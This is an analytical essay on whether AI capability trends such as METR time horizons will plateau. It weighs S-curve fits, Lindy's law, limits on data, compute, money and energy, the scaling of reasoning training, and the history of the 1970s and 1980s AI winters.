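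Whether a logistic curve has an inflection point depends on the scale. It has none on a logarithmic scale, because it bends downwards from the beginning. Fitting the curve to time horizons in minutes amounts to treating each extra minute as an equal gain in ability. Lewis shows how odd this is in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. If ability rose in proportion to the METR time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5 put together.

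Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and wrote that later data should decide which forecasting models had done better. Their own curve has since proved more fragile than the exponential forecasts. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position*. Its abstract repeats that the inflection point has passed, still aims to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and adds a call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts. It does not mention the AI models that exceeded the curve.

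### When one curve ends and another begins

The paper's other model, which flattens only after about July 2026, is harder to dismiss. It multiplies an S-curve for the base language model by one for reasoning. Ge and colleagues say the assumption that the two parts multiply is critical to their theory and needs substantial work to validate. They also say each part could be divided further, for example into better data and better training methods.

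Suppose ability is the product of four factors, each of which doubles every 24 months until it reaches its own ceiling. Together they double ability every 6 months. As the factors level off one by one, the doubling time lengthens to 8 months, then 12, then 24, and growth stops when the last one levels off. If a new factor starts growing at the same rate each time an old one levels off, the doubling time stays at 6 months indefinitely.

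Ge and colleagues prove their theorem for any fixed number of components that follow S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. Ability grows exponentially before the first inflection point and more slowly after each one. After the last, it is within a factor of four of its maximum. The plateau therefore depends on the number of components being fixed. Using the theorem to predict a plateau in 2026 requires assuming that reasoning is the last component, which neither the theorem nor METR's data can establish. The paper's own account of recent progress counts against that assumption, since scale and basic instruction tuning drove many of the gains before GPT-4, and reasoning methods arrived afterwards.

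In April 2026 Epoch AI published a test relevant to the two-part idea. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, scored their forecasts against later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures of ability, including the METR time horizon, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

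That supports the decision to model reasoning separately, but it also means reasoning showed no sign of levelling off by the spring of 2026. However, none of the eight curves tested could have represented a gradual approach to a plateau, though two could have captured a sudden drop in the growth rate. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

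METR's plot could not have shown over the summer whether a plateau had begun in July, because the task suite gave no reliable time-horizon estimates above 16 hours. METR's November report is evidence against such a plateau, at least for work that a program can check.

A trend made of successive S-curves can stop if the next technology doesn't arrive in time. The record speed of aircraft rose through a series of S-curves as engineers went from propellers to turbojets and then to engines that work partly as ramjets. Each technology improved until it neared its limits, and a better one took over. The series ended at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, a record that a Lockheed SR-71 set in 1976 and still holds. According to Astral Codex Ten, the trend stopped because the economic and regulatory will to build anything faster ran out.

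### Lindy's law

If curve fitting cannot predict when a trend will end, a forecaster needs another default. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law, which predicts that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He applies it only to processes that the forecaster does not understand. For example, if a sign says that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely, but if the sign says 100,000 years, one is very unlikely because the visitor would have had to arrive just as that long wait was ending.

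The formula follows from the assumption that the observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. Let *T* be the trend's total length and *t* its age now. The fraction already past, *t*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend survives for at least another *s* years if *T* is greater than *t* + *s*, which means that *t*/*T* is less than *t*/(*t* + *s*). The probability of that is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so

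*P(ends within s years) = s / (t + s)*

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which gives seven years, and calculates a 2/9 (22 percent) chance that the trend ends within two more years. The chance that it ends within the next year is 1/8.

The start date does a great deal of work. Alexander concedes that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and other dates are just as defensible.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years | Lasts another ten years | Equivalent φ per year |
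|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when large-scale training on graphics processors began | 14 years | 12.5% | 58% | 0.94 |
| 2019, the start of METR's plot | 7 years | 22% | 41% | 0.88 |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 17% | 0.71 |

The last column connects the rule to the damped trend, in which a trend survives each period with probability φ. Under Lindy's law, a trend that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + 1) chance of surviving the next one, so the law damps young trends more heavily than old ones. Over three years, the seven-year version gives the same average growth as a damped trend with φ of about 0.88, if growth stops when the trend ends. For a METR time horizon of 5 hours that has been doubling every seven months, this gives about 82 hours after three years, compared with 177 for pure extrapolation. Dating the trend from 2024 instead gives 32 hours, and dating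 it from 2012 gives 114.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, but seven years is the median. The distribution has no finite mean. If the remaining life is capped at 100 years, the average is 19 years. With a cap of 10,000 years it is 51, and it keeps growing as the cap rises because there is always a small chance of a much longer trend. There is a 90 percent chance that a seven-year-old trend will end between 4 months and 133 years from now.

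A trend also counts as over when it changes shape in any way, including by speeding up. On that reading, METR's seven-month trend ended in 2024, when growth accelerated, and the current trend's age should be counted from then. The 22 percent is therefore the combined chance of a plateau, a slowdown or a further acceleration, and the rule can't be used to divide it among them.

The weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life. People notice trends after they have become impressive, which may be late. If observers arrive at random but only in the second half, the probability of the trend ending within *s* years doubles to 2*s*/(*t* + *s*), for *s* up to *t*, and the 22 percent becomes 44. This bias probably applies to AI, where public interest surged after ChatGPT, but nobody has measured how strong it is.

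Another complaint is that a forecaster who applies the rule every day will be wrong on the last day, when the forecast is that the trend is only half over. That is true, but for a trend of any length, the median forecast is too low throughout the first half of the trend's life and too high throughout the second, so the errors balance over the whole life. The rule is therefore reasonable when little else is known about a trend, but it gives poor warning that the trend is about to end.

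### Plateaus called too early, and bends that came

Alexander supports the rule with a list of forecasters who expected trends to bend too soon. One example is the *World Energy Outlook*, which forecast every year that new solar installations would level off or even fall, while deployment kept growing at the same rate. These predictions were close to a no-change forecast for yearly additions, repeated after each miss. There was good reason to expect continued growth, since the cost of solar modules had been falling by about 10 percent a year.

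His other example from outside AI is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. He thinks the fall may have stopped in South Korea in 2025, while it continues in Colombia and Chile. So it was reasonable to forecast that birth rates would eventually flatten, but each new forecast wrongly had the flattening start immediately.

World population growth slowed after the mid-1960s, when there were 3.3 billion people and the total was rising by about 2 percent a year. Extending that rate gives 10.2 billion for 2022, which is 0.35 doublings above the actual 8 billion. A forecast of no further growth would have been 1.3 doublings too low. Adding 66 million people every year, the increase in the mid-1960s, would have given 7.1 billion, which is closer than either. Extrapolating the exponential missed the slowdown but was still much more accurate than assuming that growth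 would stop.

Population growth slowed mainly because birth rates fell, so a forecaster who drew a straight line through birth rates would have predicted the slowdown. Whether a forecaster counts as an extrapolator or a believer in mean reversion can depend on which quantity they chart, and the quantity closer to the cause is usually the better one to extrapolate.

Aircraft speed is the hardest of these cases for Lindy's law. By 1976 the record had been rising for about seventy years, so the law gave only a 2/72, or 3 percent, chance that the trend would end within two more years, but it ended immediately. One such case doesn't refute a rule that gives it a 3 percent chance. Still, an engineer who understood the limits of ramjets, or an economist who asked who would pay for a faster aircraft, could have given a much better forecast.

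A steep trend in AI has also ended early. In 2018 the 3.4-month doubling in training compute was about five years old, and Lindy's law would have given it a one in six chance of ending within a year, but it ended almost at once. Forecasts of acceleration have failed too. In August 2025 tdko noted that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published that April, reached a METR time horizon of 4 hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. GPT-5 was at 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached a little more than an hour in February 2026, about two doublings short of 4 hours.

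Alexander chose his examples to illustrate one kind of mistake, so they cannot show how often it happens. A fair test would need every published forecast of a plateau, including those that came true. The closest existing test is Farmer and Lafond's hindcast of technology costs, in which undamped trends showed no systematic bias for up to 11 years. This is better evidence for extrapolation than the solar and birth-rate charts, although it covers only costs and has its own selection problem, because some technologies dropped out of the record.

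### A chart without a cause

Some critics reject trend extrapolation altogether. They argue that a chart of past values contains no information about whether the process behind it will continue, so a forecast needs an account of what drives the growth and what might stop it. Investors do not value a company by extending its last three years of sales growth indefinitely, since a steep rise could be the start of a lasting change or the middle of a fad.

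Causal knowledge does beat extrapolation where it exists, and Alexander accepts this part of the objection. But he thinks anyone who says that AI will never reach a particular level should either present a model of the dynamics or accept Lindy's law as the default. This is a fair demand of anyone who names a date for the plateau, though it is less fair to a critic who declines to forecast. A government or company that has to plan for 2028 cannot decline, because a plan that ignores further growth amounts to a forecast of no change.

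S-curve forecasts also need a causal explanation. Ge and colleagues gave one, in which gains from base models and then from reasoning level off, but they estimated the ceilings from the curve fit rather than from anything known about language models. In *All exponentials are eventually s-curves*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant argues that a model with a bend must be better than one without, since everyone knows the bend will come. Another replies that a bend is useful only if there is a principled reason to put the limit in a particular place, and that actual attempts to predict when the bend will come have been "usually really far off".

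A forecaster can account for the bend in an S-curve without predicting its date, by spreading probability over many possible dates. Lindy's law does this crudely, and a damped trend does it with a constant chance of the trend ending in each period. Both give a lower forecast than pure extrapolation and a higher one than a plateau that begins today, and neither requires knowing the ceiling.

Forecasters know something about AI, but less than the Zika researchers knew about mosquitoes. According to Alexander, they know how data centres work and what they cost to build. They are unsure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data. Scaling laws are the regular relations between a model's performance and the compute and data used to train it, and nobody can yet explain why they hold or whether they might fail. Forecasters can therefore give a reasoned date for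 a slowdown in spending or chip supply much more easily than for a slowdown in ability.

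## Predicted limits on data, money, energy and returns to scale

Most forecasts that AI progress will slow or stop predict that developers will run out of something, such as text, money, electricity or chips. Unlike a fitted S-curve, these forecasts give a reason why progress would slow. They often include a date, and several of those dates have now passed.

AI ability has tended to improve with the logarithm of the resources used. If each tenfold increase in computing power produces the same gain on a test, three such gains require a thousandfold increase. Steady progress therefore requires exponentially growing resources, and it slows when one of them stops growing that fast and developers find no substitute.

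### Training text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, a stage called pre-training. The ideal amount of text grows with the square root of the computing budget, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated when the supply of text would run out.

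The largest training set in October 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and training sets were doubling about every 16 months. Villalobos and colleagues put the world's stock of high-quality text at about 9 trillion words. They counted text that had passed some filter, such as books, news, scientific papers and well-rated web pages. That stock was growing by only 4 to 5 percent a year. They expected developers to exhaust it before 2026, and to exhaust lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

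Training sets did reach that size on schedule. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or roughly 11 trillion words. The predicted slowdown did not follow, because developers found ways to extract good text from sources that had been classed as low-quality. Villalobos and colleagues had listed this possibility among the reasons their forecast might fail.

In 2024 they revised the forecast, this time counting the whole indexed web, which they put at about 400 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repeated use. Their median forecast was that a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use all of it in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, this would happen about a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

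It is too early to score the revised forecast. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run is now about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and would reach 5 × 10²⁸ in mid-2028, which matches the median date. But a growing share of training compute goes to work other than pre-training. If that share is half, as it apparently was for Grok 4, the text would last about five months longer, the time compute takes to double.

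Villalobos and colleagues never expected the shortage to end AI progress. They considered several ways round it:

- **Text written by AI.** OpenAI's models alone were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training repeatedly on a model's own output can make later models worse, but the method had worked in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers.
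- **Private text.** Social media and messaging apps would raise the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens. This would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy.
- **Paid writers.** Ten million people typing full time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Better use of data.** Developers were already cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly by learning more from the same text.

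Developers have relied heavily on model-generated training data. Nvidia trained one of its Llama-Nemotron models on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini. The gains have been largest in subjects with checkable answers, where Villalobos and colleagues saw the most promise. They were unsure whether the method would work where answers are hard to check. Models did poorly on open-ended research tasks in METR's November 2026 results, which suggests that this difficulty remains.

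### The cost of a training run

In 2018, OpenAI found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Ryan Carey quickly objected that the trend could last only a few more years before the largest experiments became unaffordable. *On AI and Compute*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes Ben Garfinkel's further conclusion that if huge increases in compute had driven recent progress, progress at that pace was unsustainable too.

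In *How Much Longer Can Computing Power Drive Artificial Intelligence Progress?*, Lohn and Musser (2022), at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, put dates on the objection. They used Google's advertised prices for its AI chips to calculate what one training run would cost if the 2018 trend continued.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the 2018 trend | Comparable project |
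|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13 billion | Search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion | One year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

If the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would move only from June 2026 to May 2027. Errors in the estimates also matter little. Lohn and Musser calculated that by December 2025 a single training run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had undercounted the chips tenfold, the date would have moved by one year, because demand that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in eleven months.

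They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already. They were right, and the largest runs had fallen behind the trend soon after 2018. Their argument ruled out growth of more than tenfold a year, but not growth of four- or fivefold a year, which is what followed.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would replace the trend. They thought that progress would come mainly from better algorithms and narrower applications, and that traffic between processors was arguably the main obstacle to larger models. The largest model they discussed, Megatron-Turing, had used 4,480 graphics processors in 2021. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 in 2025, using about 1,600 times the compute of GPT-3. At their 2022 prices, that run would cost about $2.6 billion, well below the $13 billion they thought improbable for a single model.

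CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Compute growth had slowed at the start of the decade, but demand has since accelerated. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for supply.

Total AI spending now far exceeds the amounts that seemed implausible for one model in 2022. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies will spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. These sums cover running models and experiments as well as the largest training runs.

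A newer version of the cost argument is that the leading labs cannot raise the money they need. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) tested this on Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Lenders have since provided almost all of that sum, including about $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

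Broadcom, which profits from the chip sales, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors charged 5.75 percent on the bulk of that debt and 8.5 percent on $4.5 billion that had no such guarantee and ranked last for repayment. So investors would lend a small part of the total directly to a young AI company, but the rest depended on suppliers with longer records. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

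Money could still become a limit once the leading labs use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total had tripled. If that gap persists for both labs, a combined share of 20 percent would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five.

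After that, the two labs can grow no faster than the whole industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling investment every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop in 2029, because even a constant yearly budget would add chips to the existing stock, and each generation of chips would be better than the last.

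### Electricity and chips

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. It considered possible limits from electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and latency, which is the unavoidable delay when thousands of processors exchange results. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest limits. The Decoder described such a run as about as large a step beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

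This was an estimate of what is possible, so growth since then can only show whether developers are on course to reach it. Fourfold growth a year from Grok 4 would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, about a year early. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a run a quarter of that size would use all public text. The full run would need about twice as much text as the web holds, so the forecast depends on developers finding other data.

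Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later and broader report, reached the same main conclusion. It projects that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing exponentially to 2030, and gives three credible reasons the trend could break. Investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly; chips or energy could run short, the only physical limit of the three; or AI could automate much of AI research and speed up progress.

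Construction time may slow compute growth before power or chips run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger clusters take longer to build. xAI completed the first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. If developers expand tenfold at each step and each step takes two years instead of one, annual growth drops from tenfold to about threefold.

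So far the slowdown is barely visible. OpenAI's data-centre power rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025, about threefold a year. The company forecasts a figure in the low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, annual growth would fall to about 2.5-fold. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so computing capacity grows faster than electricity use.

Scarcity has instead raised the price of computing. Epoch AI found that by May 2026 the hourly cost of renting a graphics processor had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Efficiency gains have partly offset the shortage. Epoch AI estimated in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its underlying computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. Such a shortage makes AI more expensive to use but does not stop the best models from improving.

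### Three reports of a wall

Other sceptics argued that more inputs would stop helping, even if developers could keep adding them. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that scaling laws were observations that might stop holding and that the field might already be near the point of diminishing returns. He wrote that models larger than GPT-3 had improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also considered neural networks too unreliable for high-stakes work and wanted developers to combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary programs do.

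Marcus's prediction about returns was wrong on the timescale the title implied. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and Ho and colleagues' trend line through 38 benchmarks shows steady gains since, including on tests of reasoning. His warning about reliability has held up better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a METR time horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success, but only a little over an hour at 80 percent. Leading AI systems now also write and run programs, which partly achieves the combination he wanted, although the core of each system is still a neural network.

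Returns to compute have always diminished, in that each equal gain takes several times as much compute as the last. This alone cannot support a forecast of a plateau, because progress slows only if inputs stop growing fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

The second episode came in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

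The reports were largely right about pre-training. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, notes that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4 and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. Part of the disappointment was predictable, because each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. If gains follow the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should deliver half the gain of a hundredfold increase.

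Anyone who concluded from the reports that AI ability was levelling off made a poor forecast. OpenAI had released o1, its first reasoning model, two months earlier. According to METR, time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 on its larger set of tasks, compared with about every seven months over the longer record.

The third episode followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users and commentators found it an incremental improvement, and Marcus called it underwhelming. Its METR time horizon did fall short of the boldest forecasts, as critics said, but it was about half a doubling above the trend of doubling every seven months, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Six months later, Opus 4.6 was two doublings above that trend.

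A disappointing product is weak evidence about a trend because people compare it with what they hoped for. The late-2024 reports were better evidence because they covered how much a specific increase in one input had achieved. They were still a poor guide to overall progress because developers had begun to expand a different input.

### Reasoning training as a new source of growth

That input was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The developer has a pre-trained model attempt many mathematics or programming problems, then adjusts it to favor the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model learns to reason at length before it answers. The training needs problems instead of web text, so it also eases the text shortage.

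Developers could expand reasoning training very quickly because it started small. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* reported that o3 had used ten times as much compute for it as o1, which came out four months earlier. At that rate, it would grow a thousandfold a year, while total training compute was growing only about fourfold a year.

The table shows why the difference cannot last. It gives the increase in total training cost when reasoning training becomes ten times larger, depending on its initial size relative to pre-training.

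| Reasoning training before the increase | Increase in total training cost |
|---|---|
| 1% of pre-training | 1.1 times |
| 10% of pre-training | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pre-training | 5.5 times |
| Ten times pre-training | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increases in reasoning training compute cost almost nothing extra. Once reasoning training is as large as pre-training, each further tenfold increase costs several times the whole previous budget, and growth in reasoning compute slows to that of total compute. Epoch AI expected this to happen within about a year, by 2026, and thought progress in reasoning might then slow.

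Reinforcement learning seems to have come to cost about as much as pre-training on time or early. xAI's July 2025 launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the model had received about as much reinforcement learning as pre-training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published that November, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

Ord also argued that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on a mathematics competition, letting the model reason with 100 times as much compute raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold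 increase in reinforcement learning compute, which would use five years of the world's electricity if it started from Grok 4's level.

He therefore expected "another jump or two" beyond GPT-5 before the cheap gains from this training ended. Developers could still let models reason for longer, but they would pay for that every time someone used the model.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputed two parts of this. OpenAI's charts have few points, and the version Ord started from had no numbers on the compute axis. Training methods also vary greatly in efficiency, and in one study of much smaller runs, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute.

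Epoch AI also expected the cost of long reasoning to fall. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 percent in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share, at roughly a third of the cost. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimated that costs fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Ord's point still applies to the newest abilities, because their costs have not had time to fall.

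*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimates that if the acceleration came from reinforcement learning catching up with pre-training, it would move the long-run trend forward once, by less than a year, and growth would then return to its old rate. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 was about 14 months ahead of the trend of doubling every seven months, slightly more than the estimate allows. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces its lead to about eight months, which is within the estimate, so the 14-month lead is not enough to refute it.

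Late 2026 should be a better test, because most of the arguments predict a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. If the METR time horizon went back to doubling every seven months, it would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to about 32 hours by December 2026. If it kept doubling every 89 days, it would reach about 127 hours. That gap of two doublings would normally be enough to tell which forecast was right, but for most of the year METR could not use its tasks to reliably estimate time horizons above 16 hours.

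METR's November report of continued exponential improvement on some checkable work does not settle whether progress is slowing to its old rate, because growth at either the old doubling time or the more recent, faster one would be exponential. Such a slowdown remains quite plausible, but nobody has yet measured one.

### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how a slower expansion of compute would affect METR's time horizon trend. In the model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Researchers improve those algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

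In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a fixed multiple of the growth in experimental compute. If training and experiments each take a steady share of the budget, both sources of progress depend on the same growth rate:

*growth rate of METR time horizon = c · growth rate of research compute*

If the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale halves, so does that of the METR time horizon. In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, the two grew at nearly the same rate, so the constant *c* is about 1. The table uses this value for the 3.4 doublings between Claude Mythos's 16 hours and one working month.

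| Growth in research compute | Doubling time of METR time horizon | Time from 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | 2 years |
| 2-fold a year | 12 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.5-fold a year | 21 months | 5.8 years |

The last row is roughly what developers would get if budgets stopped growing and only the performance of chips per dollar improved.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. On those projections, the METR time horizon reaches one month in 2033, instead of in 2029 as on the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the growth towards them happens after the slowdown.

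Whitfill and colleagues tested one assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. METR time horizon rose with compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within families and tests, or 95 percent after adjusting for models whose amount of training text did not suit their size. The line flattened a little at the top. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks and do not regard the test as decisive.

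Recent progress is harder to reconcile with the model. A time horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold. With *c* fixed, compute would have had to grow as fast as the time horizon. Reasoning training raised ability much faster than the compute budget grew, and the model has no term for a new method. Its dates for a one-month METR time horizon are therefore probably too late, since the gains since 2024 have already covered much of the distance.

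The model could also fail if AI systems took over AI research and improved algorithms without needing much more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume this does not happen, because they treat compute rather than researchers' labour as the limit on new ideas.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on LessWrong, starts from similar assumptions but predicts a longer delay. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, when spending can no longer rise and natural text runs out. Progress that would take six years at the recent pace would then take 20 to 25 years. Crucial abilities that AI still lacked by about 2030 might take decades to reach.

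Both forecasts depend on a slowdown that does not yet appear in the spending figures for 2026. They also depend on no new method sustaining progress in the 2030s as reasoning training did after 2024. There is only one clear example of a new method doing this, which is too few to estimate how often it will happen.

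## AI winters as evidence for reversal

Limits on data, money or chips would slow AI progress, but a reversal is a stronger claim. The main historical evidence for it is the two "AI winters", the funding cuts of the 1970s and the collapse of the expert-systems industry from the late 1980s. Both times, funding and prestige fell while computing power kept doubling about every two years. The winters are therefore much better evidence for a future fall in investment than for a fall in ability.

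### The cuts of the 1970s

AI research depended on public money for decades after the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, supplied most American AI funding from the 1960s to the 1990s. At first it attached few conditions. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

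Three decisions withdrew much of this support:

- **1966:** ALPAC, a scientific panel that reviewed machine translation for US agencies, found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none soon would. The US government cancelled its funding for translation projects.
- **1973:** The mathematician James Lighthill criticised AI research in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. The British government ended support for the field in all but two universities.
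- **Early 1970s:** Congress barred DARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose.

In *There Was No "First AI Winter"*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh denies that these cuts amounted to a winter. He writes that the Council commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, at Edinburgh. Congress acted because it feared, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over universities. Neither decision was simply a response to AI's results.

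The field also kept growing. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main US computing society, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23 percent a year, compared with about 19 percent a year over the previous four years. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", as cited in Muehlhauser (2016), a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

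Membership measures interest rather than funding or results. The best-known laboratories did lose funding, and progress there may have slowed. Danny Hillis visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. By the time he joined a few years later, researchers had found that the methods from their simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems. The 1970s look like a funding cut at a few prominent laboratories, perhaps with a plateau in results, rather than a reversal of the whole field.

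### The collapse of expert systems

The late 1980s fit the word "winter" much better. The boom before them came from expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers collect by interviewing specialists. The computer maker DEC said it saved more than $40 million a year by using XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each customer's order, and a related system. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in the field at about $1 billion in 1985.

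In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott opened a conference panel by describing a worst-case "AI winter" scenario for the next five years. The Pentagon's self-driving vehicles would fail, Japan would abandon its national project to build intelligent computers, every start-up would go under, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that this was happening as described by the end of the decade. Few forecasts of an AI reversal have given a date and come true, and McDermott considered this one unlikely.

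Symbolics was the leading maker of Lisp machines, workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues give its product revenue in *Symbolics, Inc* as $101.6 million in fiscal 1986, $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. The company had forecast growth, but even a no-change forecast made in 1986 would have been 83 percent too high for 1988. Revenue from training and consulting doubled over the same period, so total revenue fell by only 29 percent. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1993, according to its *Debtor's Motion to Dismiss*.

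Progress in computing caused part of this collapse. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun sold to far more customers, became much cheaper and overtook the specialised machines. A forecaster who extrapolated the price and speed of ordinary computers would have had good reason to expect Lisp machine sales to fall.

Other causes were specific to the product or to government budgets. Expert systems gave unreliable answers outside their narrow subject and could not learn. By 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its own expert systems. DARPA dropped its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, partly because of wider budget cuts. The "Star Wars" missile-defence programme had paid for many expert systems that ran on Symbolics machines, so its end also hurt sales.

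| Episode | What fell | What kept rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | US money for machine translation; British money outside two universities; DARPA grants without conditions | SIGART membership, 2.8-fold from 1973 to 1978; mentions of AI in English-language texts; computing power |
| Late 1980s onwards | Symbolics' product revenue, by 45 percent in two years; mentions of AI, by more than two thirds by 2010; Turing Awards for AI, with none from 1995 to 2010 | Speech recognition; AI publications and funding in South Korea; computing power |

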